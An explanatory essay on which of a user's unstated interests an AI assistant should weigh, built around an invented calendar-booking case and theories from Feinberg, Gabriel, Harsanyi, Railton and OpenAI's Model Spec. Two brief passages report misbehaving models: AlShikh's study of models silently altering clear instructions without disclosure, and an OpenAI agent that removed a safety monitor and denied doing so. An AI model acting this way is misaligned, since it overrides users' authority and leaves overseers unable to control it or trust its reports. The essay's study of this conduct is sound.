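# What AI systems should count as a person's legitimate interests beyond stated preferences

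## Requests, preferences and interests

An AI assistant is a program that takes instructions in ordinary language and carries out tasks for its user. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an advanced assistant as an agent that plans and executes sequences of actions on a user's behalf, in line with the user's expectations. Users tell assistants what they want, but no request includes everything the user cares about. Someone who asks for a cheap flight may also care about getting enough sleep and not leaving on their sister's birthday. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about which of these unmentioned concerns an assistant should count. Some start from what the person asks for or chooses, and others from what the person would want if well informed. Still others consider how well the person's life goes, what the person has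 a real opportunity to do, or what an assistant's job involves.

An invented case makes the answers easier to compare. Dana tells her assistant, which can read her calendar and messages, to book six one-hour client calls into her free evenings next week. Her calendar looks free every evening from Monday to Friday, with room for three calls each evening. But Dana has promised her father in a message that she will keep Thursday evening free for a hospital visit. She also usually has dinner with a friend on Tuesdays, which neither of them puts in a calendar. In the easy version, every client can do Monday, Wednesday or Friday, and the nine slots on those evenings are more than enough. In the hard version, one client can only do Thursday.

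Dana's request is the sentence she typed. A preference is a ranking of options, such as one arrangement of the week over another. She can state a preference, or her choices can suggest it, as months of Tuesday dinners suggest that she would rather not work on Tuesday evenings. She has an interest in something if she gains or loses by how it goes, whether or not she has asked for it. The three usually coincide, which is why people use the words loosely, but they can differ. Dana may request a Thursday call she does not prefer, because she forgot about the hospital. She may prefer to take calls until midnight even though that is bad for her. And if one of the six clients is about to go bankrupt owing her money, she has an interest in finding out, though she has no preference about it because it has never occurred to her.

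The idea of an interest as a stake comes from the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984), the first volume of his study of what the criminal law may forbid. Feinberg defined harm as a setback to someone's interests, and he modeled interests on commercial stakes. A woman who has put her savings into a company stands to gain or lose with its fortunes, whatever she feels about it. Her interests are all the things in which she has a stake of this sort. A want creates such a stake only if it is a lasting aim in which the person has invested some hope or effort.

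Feinberg divided interests into two kinds. Welfare interests are the conditions nearly everyone needs whatever their goals, including health, freedom from crippling pain, emotional stability, enough money, the ability to keep up friendships, and some freedom from interference. Ulterior aims are a person's ultimate goals, such as writing a novel, raising a family or holding public office. A serious setback to a welfare interest endangers all of a person's ulterior aims at once, but someone whose welfare interests are all secure may still not have a good life. The division matters in practice for an AI assistant, which can presume that a stranger needs sleep and an income but has to learn from her whether she wants to double the size of her business or thinks of herself above all as a daughter.

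Feinberg also allowed that a person can care about someone else's good so steadily that she acquires a stake of her own in it. If Dana cares about her father in that way, the hospital visit is her interest as well as his, and the hard version is as much a conflict among Dana's own interests as a conflict between her and him. Feinberg's account identifies which interests to weigh but leaves the weighing to some further principle.

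### Six things an assistant could aim at

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished six things an AI system could be aligned with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. He mostly considered one person and one agent, so his list fits Dana's case well.

An assistant that followed instructions would take Dana's request literally. It would treat blank time in her calendar as free, accept any six of the fifteen slots, and give Thursday to the client who can only do Thursday. Gabriel illustrates the danger with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. He also describes an agent that was trained to maximise its score in the computer game CoastRunners and circled collecting points without ever finishing the race. The score was a proxy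 for racing well, just as a blank calendar is a proxy for free time. Gabriel argues that even an almost correct proxy can lead to disaster when a system pursues it hard enough.

Suppose the assistant aims instead at what Dana intends. By "free evenings" she surely meant evenings with nothing planned, and she has plans on Thursday and probably on Tuesday too. So the assistant books the calls for Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and a competent reading of the request is enough to solve the easy version. Much of what looks like concern for a user's unspoken interests may be no more than this kind of reading. In the hard version, Dana meant six calls and she meant free evenings, but she cannot have both. Gabriel cites the philosopher Michael Bratman for the view that intentions belong to larger plans, which are typically partial, with details that people fill in later. Dana's plan is missing the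 detail the assistant needs. It can book five calls and ask her about the sixth, but if it has to decide before she replies, her intention provides no further guidance. Gabriel also points out that intentions can be misinformed or harmful, and reading them more accurately does not fix that.

Revealed preferences are what a person's behaviour suggests she prefers. On this target the Tuesday dinner gets firm protection, since Dana has chosen it over work week after week. Thursday depends on her record. If she has put her father off before when a client pressed her, the assistant books the call. Gabriel has several objections, and the hard version brings out most of them:

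- Any stretch of behaviour fits many different sets of goals. Dana may have put her father off because she ranks clients above him, because the rent was due, or because he had told her he didn't mind.
- Behaviour is informative only about choices people actually face. Gabriel mentions emergencies as a morally important case that observers rarely see, and a hospital visit may have no precedent in Dana's records at all.
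- People choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or a steep discounting of the future.
- People also adapt to what they can get. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen on how those who have had few opportunities become reconciled to deprivation. If Dana has not had a free evening for ten years, she may have stopped wanting one.

A more basic, philosophical objection is that it is not clear why past choices should have authority over what an assistant ought to do. They are evidence, perhaps of happiness or autonomy, but Gabriel thinks they are weak evidence.

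Informed preferences are those Dana would have if she were rational and knew the relevant facts. She may have forgotten Thursday when she typed the request. She may not know that the client would happily wait a week, or that the doctors will give her father his results that evening. The answer in the hard version now depends on such facts. If the client would wait, an informed Dana moves the call. If the client would take a large contract elsewhere, she might take the call and send her brother to the hospital. Gabriel has two reservations. The first is that somebody has to correct the preferences Dana displays, so the assistant no longer relies on observation alone. The second, which follows David Hume, is that someone can be fully informed and reason well about means while pursuing any goal, including a cruel or self-destructive one.

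Gabriel's fifth target is interests, by which he means wellbeing, or what is best for the person "objectively speaking". This is narrower than Feinberg's notion of a stake. The goods he names include health, security, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth, and he draws on the economics of human development, which measures welfare by people's capabilities. An assistant with this aim would keep both Tuesday and Thursday clear. It might also spread the calls at two an evening so that Dana has some of each evening to herself, although she didn't ask for that. In the hard version it would lean towards the hospital, although Dana's financial security would count against that choice. Gabriel thinks that people disagree less about the core elements of wellbeing than about what it is rational to want, and that an assistant guided by those elements would not help its user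 to self-harm. His objection to this target is that something, such as stealing, may be in my interest without my being entitled to it.

The last possible target is values, where the assistant does what is morally right by the standards of the person or society it serves. Dana's promise counts because it is a promise, even if she gets nothing out of the evening. Only her father can waive his claim on Thursday, so the assistant leaves her plans for that evening alone unless he releases her. The client has claims too, including a claim not to be told falsely that Dana is ill. Gabriel prefers this approach because moral principles can combine direction by the user with limits drawn from other people's interests and rights. Someone still has to choose the principles, and he argues that the task is to find fair ones that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, since they will not agree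 on which are true.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that Gabriel defines values too vaguely for anyone to build on. It proposes treating values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely means to something else. An assistant could apply this definition by asking Dana how she decided the last time work and family clashed, and what she was paying attention to.

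In the easy version, booking Monday, Wednesday and Friday is acceptable on all six targets, though an assistant that followed only instructions would have no reason to prefer those days. The targets lead to different choices when Dana cannot have everything, or when her past behaviour is a poor guide to what matters to her.

### When is an interest legitimate?

People discussing AI assistants often confuse two meanings of "legitimate interest." The first is that the interest is really the user's own (ownership). The second is that an assistant may weigh it, given the assistant's role and the claims of other people (admissibility). An interest must meet both conditions to count as legitimate.

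Some interests are excluded because they belong to someone else. If the company behind the assistant earns a fee when calls run through its own video service, that fee is the company's interest, even if the assistant recommends the service to Dana. Her father's wish for company at the hospital is his interest, and becomes hers only to the extent that she has a stake in it. An assistant may still have to respect his claim, but for his sake rather than hers. Adaptive preferences are harder to classify. If Dana no longer wants free evenings, her indifference is sincere, but theories of welfare and capability disagree about whether it is her own or a product of her circumstances.

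The economist John Harsanyi gives a clear example of an interest that fails on admissibility. In "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977), he defended a utilitarianism that builds the social good from individual preferences, with equal weight for each person, but excludes antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarian ethics rests on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anybody to help him hurt another. He did not deny that people have these preferences or that satisfying them would please those people.

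Excluding a malicious preference is a stronger measure than outweighing it. Suppose a thousand people each take a small pleasure in one man's humiliation. If a planner simply adds up preferences, the man's suffering may outweigh their pleasure, but a large enough crowd would reverse the result. If the planner gives their pleasure zero weight, the size of the crowd makes no difference. Now suppose Dana wants one call at seven on Wednesday because a colleague she resents is due to present to the same client at that hour. Although the wish is entirely her own, Harsanyi's rule gives it no weight. Gabriel raises the same problem about malicious preferences and extends it to preferences about how other people live, for instance about their sexuality, which could restrict those people's freedom if a system counted them automatically.

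But Harsanyi was writing about social choice, and ill will is only a small part of what an assistant has to sort out. Dana's sleep is her own interest and isn't antisocial, but that doesn't settle whether a program she uses for booking calls should rearrange her week to protect it. That depends on what she has engaged the program to do. Gabriel and colleagues argue that assistants must respond appropriately to the competing claims of users, developers and society, but this doesn't establish how much weight each claim should get. The two tests, whether something is in Dana's interest and whether her assistant may act on it, need separate answers. Otherwise the assistant might act unasked because sleep matters to her, or conclude that sleep isn't in her interest because it may not act on it.

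### Agents that read mail and calendars

An assistant that received only Dana's one sentence would not learn about her father and would have little to weigh. Assistants for ordinary users gained access to more than the user's request in autumn 2026, when two large companies released personal agents, programs that connect to a person's accounts and act through them.

Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September. In *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, Albergotti (2026) likens it to a computer on Meta's servers that can connect to and control a user's email, calendar or health information. According to Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse*, the user decides whether Muse may only read mail or also send it, and Muse checks before it sends an email or buys something. It also makes unprompted suggestions and acts on details a person mentioned only once. In one of Meta's examples,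 it remembers friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations.

OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots, always-on agents inside ChatGPT. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, reports that each Dot has its own cloud computer and can reach more than 4,000 apps. When a Dot has no assigned task, it looks for ways to help, but its access to the user's apps is then read-only, so it could notice Dana's clash on Thursday but could not move a call. Actions that might touch a user's accounts or share information must pass a separate automatic check. On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Individual users had previously needed a $100 plan, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*.

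These agents already handle some scheduling. OpenAI's December announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, lists everyday uses that include spotting a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helping to rearrange the shifts. In *Vibe Check*, Shipper (2026) describes testing a Dot before launch. While he was rescheduling a flight, it warned him that the new time clashed with a meeting request he had not yet read. He also found the product too buggy to recommend at that point, with dropped messages and frequent permission problems.

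The companies want agents to do much more than run errands. In an essay quoted in ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that everyone's agent will work around the clock to improve their relationships, health and career, and will free up time for the things they enjoy. To do that, an agent needs some view of which relationships matter to the user and how they want to spend the time. The access controls on Muse and Dots let a user decide what an agent may read, send or buy, but even if Dana set them all carefully, her agent would still have to work out whether Tuesday evening is free.

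## The view that assistants should serve what people ask for and choose

The simplest answer is that Dana decides whether Tuesday evening is free. On the preference view, an assistant should bring about what its user prefers, and learn what that is from her requests and choices. Her health and friendships count only as much as she cares about them.

One argument for this view is that people usually know their own lives best. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the most ordinary person has far better means of knowing her own feelings and circumstances than anyone else has. Dana knows how tired evening calls leave her, which clients pay late and whether her friend minds eating at nine. Little of that is in her calendar or messages. An assistant that fills the gaps with what suits most people will guess wrong whenever Dana differs from them.

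She also has authority over her evenings, and she would keep it even if the assistant knew better. A friend who secretly cancelled three of her calls would wrong her, even if she slept well as a result. The company behind an assistant has a further reason to defer, because its views would reach everyone who uses the product. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that if the company trained its models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be ruling on morality for a very large public. Training an assistant on a company's view of how people should spend their evenings would raise the same problem.

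Finally, anyone can check the work against a stated request. If Dana asks for six calls and gets four, she can see that something went wrong, but she would struggle to show that an assistant had failed to make her flourish. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) used this kind of check to measure how often models depart from instructions. AlShikh gave 15 models 145 business tasks, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. The instructions were all lawful and clear, and he counted how often a model weakened or altered them without disclosing the change. Claude Opus 5.5 did this on 42.8% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 on 29.7%, compared with 5.8% for the other 13 models combined. When he challenged 65 of the Claude overrides, about three quarters of the replies included an admission that the model had substituted its own judgment.

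Some of those silent changes may have helped the people who asked. A softened contract clause, for example, can save a company from a lawsuit. But AlShikh could count the changes without deciding whether they helped, and a user who is never told about a change can't judge it for herself. His method does require a clear instruction to compare the result with, which "free evenings" doesn't provide.

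### Preferences as evidence

The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman gives preferences a large role but doesn't equate satisfying them with welfare. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), he defines a preference as a total comparative evaluation, meaning a ranking of options that takes in everything the person considers relevant, including duty and other people's good as well as her own advantage. Someone may prefer visiting a friend in hospital to spending the evening on the sofa, even though she expects to enjoy the sofa more, so getting what she prefers need not leave her better off. Preferences also depend on beliefs. Someone who prefers a medicine because she wrongly thinks it is safe doesn't benefit from getting it.

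Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson propose instead that preferences are evidence of welfare. Dana's preferences can indicate what is good for her without making it good, just as a good doctor's recommendation is evidence that a treatment will work but doesn't make it work. Her preferences are good evidence when she is choosing with her own benefit in mind, knows the relevant facts, and is a competent judge of such things. One attraction of this position is that the people who build an assistant can rely on preferences without first agreeing on what welfare is.

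Dana's wish for six calls meets the conditions fairly well. She knows what she earns, she has taken evening calls before, and by the end of the week she will know whether six was too many. But if she forgot about the hospital when she typed the request, it is hardly evidence about Thursday. The conditions are generally easier to meet in choices that people make often and whose results they soon feel, such as what time to start work, than in choices they make once or whose bad effects appear years later. We would need data on recommender systems to know how far clicks and ratings meet the conditions.

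Hausman's argument may also be a problem for defenders of the preference view. If preferences are only evidence, other evidence can outweigh them, so an assistant with good grounds to think Dana is exhausted would have a reason to discount her request. A defender can reply that Dana has the authority to decide even when she is wrong. The assistant can then use Hausman's conditions to judge when to raise a concern, but after raising it, the assistant should do as Dana says because she has that authority.

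### Assistance games

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, at the University of California, Berkeley, published a mathematical model of a machine that serves preferences it doesn't know. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and researchers now usually call it an assistance game. It works like this:

1. The user and the assistant act in the same world. Dana can type, accept or decline, and the assistant can book, ask or wait.
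2. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a, b; θ). It depends on the state of the world s, on Dana's action a, on the assistant's action b, and on a parameter θ, which stands for everything Dana cares about and how much she cares about it.
3. Dana knows θ. The assistant starts with only a probability for each value θ might have.
4. Whatever Dana says or does is evidence about θ, and the assistant revises its probabilities accordingly.
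5. The assistant chooses the plan with the highest expected total reward, averaged over the values of θ that it still thinks possible.

Step 4 requires an assumption about how Dana's behaviour reflects her preferences. A common one is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they are more likely to choose an option the better it is for them, but sometimes make mistakes.

Some invented numbers illustrate the calculation in the hard version. Suppose the assistant at first thinks Dana is equally likely to rank the hospital visit above or below the Thursday call. Then it reads the message in which she promised her father the evening. It estimates that she would have sent such a message with probability 0.7 if the visit mattered more to her and 0.3 if the call did. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the visit matters more to her rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

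Suppose booking the call is worth 4 to Dana if the call comes first and −10 if the visit does, and keeping Thursday free is worth 0. With a 30% chance that the call comes first, booking has an expected value of 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 10, or −5.8. Suppose also that interrupting her to ask subtracts 0.5. She will say yes only if the call comes first, so asking has an expected value of 0.3 × 4 − 0.5, or 0.7, and the assistant asks. It would book without asking only if it were more than 95% sure that the call came first. If the interruption subtracted more than 1.2 instead, the assistant would keep Thursday free without asking.

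The assistant in this model treats Dana's request as only one piece of evidence about what she wants (θ), alongside how she has spent past Tuesdays. Rohin Shah and colleagues showed in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) that a machine can also learn what people want from how they have left their surroundings. An unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have been taking care to walk round it. Similarly, months of Tuesday evenings without a client call suggest that Dana has been keeping those evenings free of calls. Nobody has to ask for sleep, because the assistant's starting probabilities can include the fact that almost everybody wants it.

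On the preference view, Dana's wish to be paid is also enough reason for the assistant to tell her that the client is about to go bankrupt. So a critic can't object that the view ignores everything the user leaves unsaid. How much an assistant can infer from a calendar and an inbox is a separate, empirical question.

Because the reward is shared, Dana also gains by making it easy to infer what she wants. The Berkeley group found that the human can do better by acting in a way that teaches the machine, even when that isn't the best way to do the task alone. Typing "not Thursday" takes Dana only two words and saves the assistant from having to ask.

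The original model assumes, unrealistically, that Dana knows θ exactly. Lawrence Chan and colleagues relaxed this assumption in 2019 with a version in which the person is still learning what she likes. A deeper problem is that the assistant defers to Dana only because her choices are evidence of what she wants. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), the Berkeley group showed that a machine unsure of a person's preferences does better by letting her veto its plans, if she chooses reasonably well. That reason to defer disappears if the machine becomes confident that it knows her preferences better than her veto reflects them. A friend who respects Dana's authority would still take no for an answer, but the assistant's makers would have to add a rule to get it to do the same.

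### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, is the closest thing in print to a rulebook for the preference view. Every instruction has a level of authority. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then instructions from developers who build products on the model, then the user's instructions, and last the defaults that context alone can override. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) explained that it put as many of its own instructions as possible at the weakest level to avoid paternalism.

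Under the 2025 rules, the model should look beyond the literal words of a request to the "plausible implicit goals and preferences" of the people involved, which is enough to protect Dana's Tuesday dinner. It may, but need not, push back politely when a request runs against the user's best interests, as far as it can infer them from the context. Once the user has decided, the model should respect the decision.

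The fourth rule concerns what OpenAI calls the scope of autonomy, which covers the sub-goals the model may pursue, the side effects that are acceptable, and when the model must stop and ask. In one example, a user wants a business trip to London booked. Before starting, the model confirms the dates, a $4,000 budget and its guess that the user prefers non-stop flights. After that, it must ask before leaving the agreed scope, even for the user's own good. A similar limit applies when the model helps with people's relationships. It may suggest how to handle a difficult colleague, but it must never message the colleague on its own initiative.

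In an assistance game, the assistant weighs the burden of asking a question against the risk of a mistake. OpenAI adds a risk that this simple calculation omits, which is that people who have to confirm every trivial step may get into the habit of approving everything. It therefore tells the model to assume that users want roughly what an average reasonable person wants, and to save its questions for consequential uncertainties. When the model is still unsure, it should choose actions that are easy to undo. For instance, if a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead.

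The Spec departs from the preference view in some places. Some rules hold whatever the user wants, such as the ban on helping to build weapons of mass destruction. Developers also outrank users. In one example, a ninth-grade student tells a maths tutor model to ignore its instructions and solve a problem, but the model keeps giving hints because the developer told it to. The 2025 version also has the model assume that users have a weak preference for kindness, truth and self-actualisation, unless there is evidence to the contrary. Many people would recognise this as a modest theory of a good life, though OpenAI calls it a preference.

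On 29 October 2026 OpenAI replaced this version with one organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, more capable models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the two values that go furthest beyond following orders. Human agency means the model should leave people better able to understand their situation and to make and carry out their own decisions. Care means it should take account of the situation of everyone its work affects, keep to social and professional norms, and do work that people can depend on. Dana's Thursday affects her father, so care gives the model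 a reason to consider him that doesn't depend entirely on her.

The updated Model Spec keeps and expands the rule about implicit goals. A new subsection explains how past conversations and memories should inform the model's view of what someone wants. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which compares the two versions, reports that the model should use this context without letting it override the details of a request. The model should also check with users who might not endorse their request on reflection. It is still allowed to push back. In an example Mowshowitz quotes, the model can mention that a user may later regret an angry email before sending it.

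OpenAI now explains more fully why the user has the last word. It warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because that substitutes the model's judgment for the user's and risks paternalism. The model may help a user reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has made. This warning also supports the 2025 rule on scope, although it is more general and doesn't mention an agreed scope.

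The requirement to control side effects was a fixed rule in 2025 and is now a default that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets this change but judges the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases. The angry email illustrates this, since almost anyone would want the warning. A harder question is how often an assistant should ask a self-employed woman whether she really wants to work in the evening.

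The new Spec also treats stated and inferred preferences differently in one respect. A user can ask the model to argue for one side of a question, but, as Newsroom America reports, the model shouldn't infer that she wants this from what it thinks she would like to hear. An assistance game has no such restriction, because all evidence about θ counts. The restriction makes sense if part of the aim is to let users see and correct what the model takes them to want.

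OpenAI says the Spec describes the behaviour it is working towards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company admits its models don't yet fully follow it. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. In AlShikh's test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol silently changed clear instructions in 12.4% of tasks.

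### Desires that an assistant creates

In the examples so far, Dana had the preferences before the assistant was involved. The British philosopher Derek Parfit described a case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that raises a problem for this view when the preferences are new. Someone proposes to inject you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. You will always have plenty of the drug, so you will satisfy the desire at once, though the injection will give you no pleasure. The rest of your life will go on as before.

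Suppose a drug gives someone a strong desire for another dose every morning for decades, and the desire is always satisfied. If a life goes better the more desires it satisfies, with strong desires counting for more, the drug is a great benefit. Parfit expected almost everyone to reject that conclusion. An assistant could do something similar on a smaller scale by sending Dana a summary at ten every night of which clients have replied. After two months she can't settle without it, yet reading it leaves her feeling no better than she did before the summaries began. If we simply count satisfied preferences, the assistant has benefited her sixty times.

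Parfit himself suggested that preference theorists could avoid this problem by counting only global preferences, those about one's life as a whole or a substantial part of it. Nearly everyone would choose a life without the drug over a life with it, however strong the morning cravings would be. An assistance game with a fixed θ gives the same answer. Dana's θ ranks whole futures, including those in which she has developed a new craving. If she ranks those futures low, the assistant has no reason to bring one about.

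But an assistant might change Dana's global preferences too. After a year of nightly summaries, she may have come to think of herself as someone who is always reachable, and be glad of it. If the assistant is judged by her earlier preferences, it must treat many welcome changes as losses, including a taste she was once sure she would never want, but if it is judged by her later ones, it can succeed by making her easier to please. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining success when people's preferences can change and an AI can influence them. Each one either allowed influence that people wouldn't want or made the AI too cautious to be of much use.

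In the 1990s, the German philosopher Christoph Fehige argued instead that what matters is avoiding frustrated preferences, so creating a desire and then satisfying it leaves a person no better off than before. This resolves the cases of the drug and the nightly summary. But few people will accept the view's other implications just to avoid the problem in Parfit's case. It implies that someone who learns to love music and then hears plenty of it has gained nothing, and that a person with no desires would lack nothing.

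A defender who relies on authority has a better reply, because she doesn't have to say which life is better. She can say that the summaries were wrong because the assistant gave Dana a new need without her agreement. If Dana had asked for help in learning to enjoy running, the assistant could rightly have set about creating that desire. This reply works only if Dana understood what she was agreeing to, so it relies partly on the view that informed preferences are the ones that count. OpenAI also relies on something outside the preference view. Its March 2026 essay cites a commitment in the Spec to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Users who keep coming back are choosing to do so, so OpenAI needs a standard other than their choices to tell which of those hours are non-beneficial.

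### What the assistant does for Dana

In the easy version, the assistant books the six calls on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, tells Dana that it kept Tuesday and Thursday clear, and explains why. It spreads the calls out to give her more rest only if something she has said or done suggests she would like that. If she replies that the Tuesday dinner is off and she would rather work, it moves a call to Tuesday.

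In the hard version, the assistant books five calls and asks about the sixth, reminding her that she promised her father Thursday evening. It doesn't write to her father to ask whether he would mind, because she only gave it the job of booking calls. If she can't answer before the client needs to know, it keeps Thursday free, since her promise is the best evidence of what she wants and a missed hospital visit is harder to put right than a delayed call. If a record showed that she put her father off whenever a client pressed her, the assistant could book the call instead.

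If Dana reads the reminder and still wants the call, the assistant books it. It may say once that she might regret the choice. On the pure preference view, her father's disappointment counts only as far as she cares about it.

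## The view that assistants should serve what people would want if well informed

Suppose Dana insists on the Thursday call because she believes the client will go elsewhere if he has to wait. He wrote an hour ago to say that the following week would be fine, but she hasn't read the message. If the assistant books the call, Dana gets what she asked for, but she asked for it only because she was wrong about the client. On the informed-preference view, the assistant should do what she would want if she had read the message. It still follows Dana's own preferences rather than someone else's idea of a good evening, but it corrects them for ignorance, haste and error.

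Harsanyi gave the best-known definition in the same essay in which he excluded malicious preferences. He defined a person's manifest preferences as those that show in her behaviour, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotion. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing. Harsanyi believed that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for her, so he thought it makes sense to say she wants something bad for her only if that want conflicts with her deeper preferences.

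In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi later applied the idea to addiction, where the person may not be missing any facts. Some addicts decide after careful thought that they want to quit, and then give in whenever the urge comes. Harsanyi counts the considered decision as the real preference, at least if the person seems serious about it. He says we must also accept it if another addict thinks just as carefully and decides to carry on. He mentions Freud, who refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he preferred to think clearly. An assistant that followed Harsanyi couldn't assume that its user would want comfort or sobriety.

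Harsanyi also discounted preferences he called spurious, such as a compulsive hand-washer's wish to wash again, or a taste someone has talked herself into because it is fashionable. Having more facts isn't enough to identify these preferences, so somebody has to judge which ones are genuine. It isn't clear that an assistant that reads Dana's mail is qualified to do that.

### Railton's informed adviser

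The American philosopher Peter Railton worked out a more careful version in "Moral Realism" (1986). He imagines giving an actual person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances, along with flawless reasoning about how to reach her goals. He calls the resulting person A+ and asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to be in A's position.

In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but can't tell. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, whereas clear fluids would soon help and would even ease his homesickness. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows all this. He also knows how little Lonnie will enjoy drinking clear fluids, but would still want Lonnie to want them.

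Railton asks what A+ wants for A rather than for herself, because their needs differ. A+ already knows everything, so she has no use for more information, but she may very much want A to have some. For example, Dana-Plus would want Dana to get a reminder about Thursday, even though she doesn't need one herself.

According to Railton, the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie's body and situation, not because Lonnie-Plus wants them. The same facts explain what Lonnie-Plus would want. This helps an assistant, which can't consult Dana-Plus but can find out when the hospital visit starts and how long the client is willing to wait.

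### If Dana has forgotten Thursday

In the easy version of the case, Dana simply forgot about the hospital when she typed her request. If she remembered it and nothing else changed, she would almost certainly want to keep Thursday free, as long as another evening would do. This view therefore gives the same answer as the preference view.

In the hard version the assistant again asks Dana about the sixth call, but it also passes on the client's message. If she can't answer in time, it has to estimate what she would choose if she knew those facts. The estimate needn't favour her father. If the hospital has written to move the visit to Friday morning, she would probably be happy to take the call on Thursday evening, and the assistant can book it.

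Suppose Dana has put her father off three times this year when a client pressed her. On the preference view, that is a reason to book the call. On the informed-preference view, whether it is a reason depends on why she did it. If she had forgotten those hospital visits too, and apologised to him afterwards, her record shows that she forgets hospital visits, not that she ranks clients above them. If she remembered every time and still chose the client, her record is a reason to book the call on both views.

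They may disagree again if Dana reads everything and then, exhausted at midnight, insists on the call. By Harsanyi's definition she may not be in a fit state to choose, so an assistant that served only her true preferences could refuse. OpenAI's warning against privately deciding what someone "really" wants is aimed at this sort of behaviour. A defender of informed preferences can accept the warning, because what is good for Dana and who gets to decide are separate questions. The assistant can then suggest that she sleep on it, and book the call if she still says yes.

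### Can one adviser compare whole lives?

An assistant can correct a mistake about Thursday with one or two facts, but helping Dana decide whether to double the size of her business is a much larger job, because the assistant needs to know what she would want after comparing whole ways of living. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) called the approach unworkable because he didn't think a fully informed adviser could make such comparisons.

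David Sobel, an American philosopher, asked how the adviser would find out what each life is like. Some experiences teach things that no description can convey, so the adviser has to live the lives, at least in imagination. If she lives them one after another, the earlier ones change how she experiences the later ones. Someone who has already been a banker in a big city can't learn what village life is like for a person who has known nothing else. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next and regains all the memories at the end, she remembers a different verdict from each life, formed by the values she held while living it. She then has no obvious standpoint from which to choose between them.

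The American philosopher Connie Rosati made two related objections in a 1995 article, which Norlin (1995) reviewed. The first is that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, and her adviser may care about other things. For example, a woman might freely point out her friends' faults without noticing how this hurts them. To understand her situation fully, the adviser would have to feel the friends' discomfort, and might then want her to stop. But the woman doesn't feel it, so she may see no reason to listen.

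Rosati's second objection is that some choices change the person making them. Someone deciding between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of "resolute obtuseness" is deciding which sensibilities to develop. The adviser would have to be capable of being either sort of person to appreciate both lives. Rosati doubts that anyone so changeable would have enough personality left to prefer one life to the other.

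Several replies weaken these objections without removing them:

- The adviser need not rank everything. Railton allowed that A+ might find several sets of wants equally good for A, in which case an assistant could describe them to Dana and leave the choice to her.
- The adviser need not be infallible. In *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate, the writer Gwern argues that Sobel's case depends on an adviser who never errs. People choose careers with a rough idea of what each would be like, and nobody thinks their choices are meaningless.
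- A person's motives include her ideals. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, argues this against Rosati. If the blunt woman would like to be kinder, her adviser's advice does connect with something she cares about.
- The adviser may need less information. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to full information, and that a standard based on all a person is capable of knowing might satisfy her. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, limits what the informed self can reasonably want for someone by what it could reliably convey to her. This suits an assistant, which has to explain its suggestions to Dana anyway.

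The last reply is the most convincing, but it gives up part of what made the view attractive. With limited information, an assistant can work out what Dana would want on Thursday, but not which of two very different lives she would choose if she really understood both.

The philosopher David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks our preferences determine what is good for us would correct them at all. Checking a watch's battery makes sense only because the correct time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. Likewise, people who correct preferences seem to assume that something is good for us regardless of what we prefer. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* goes further and argues that Harsanyi's reasons for moving from actual to informed preferences lead to the conclusion that happiness is what ultimately matters.

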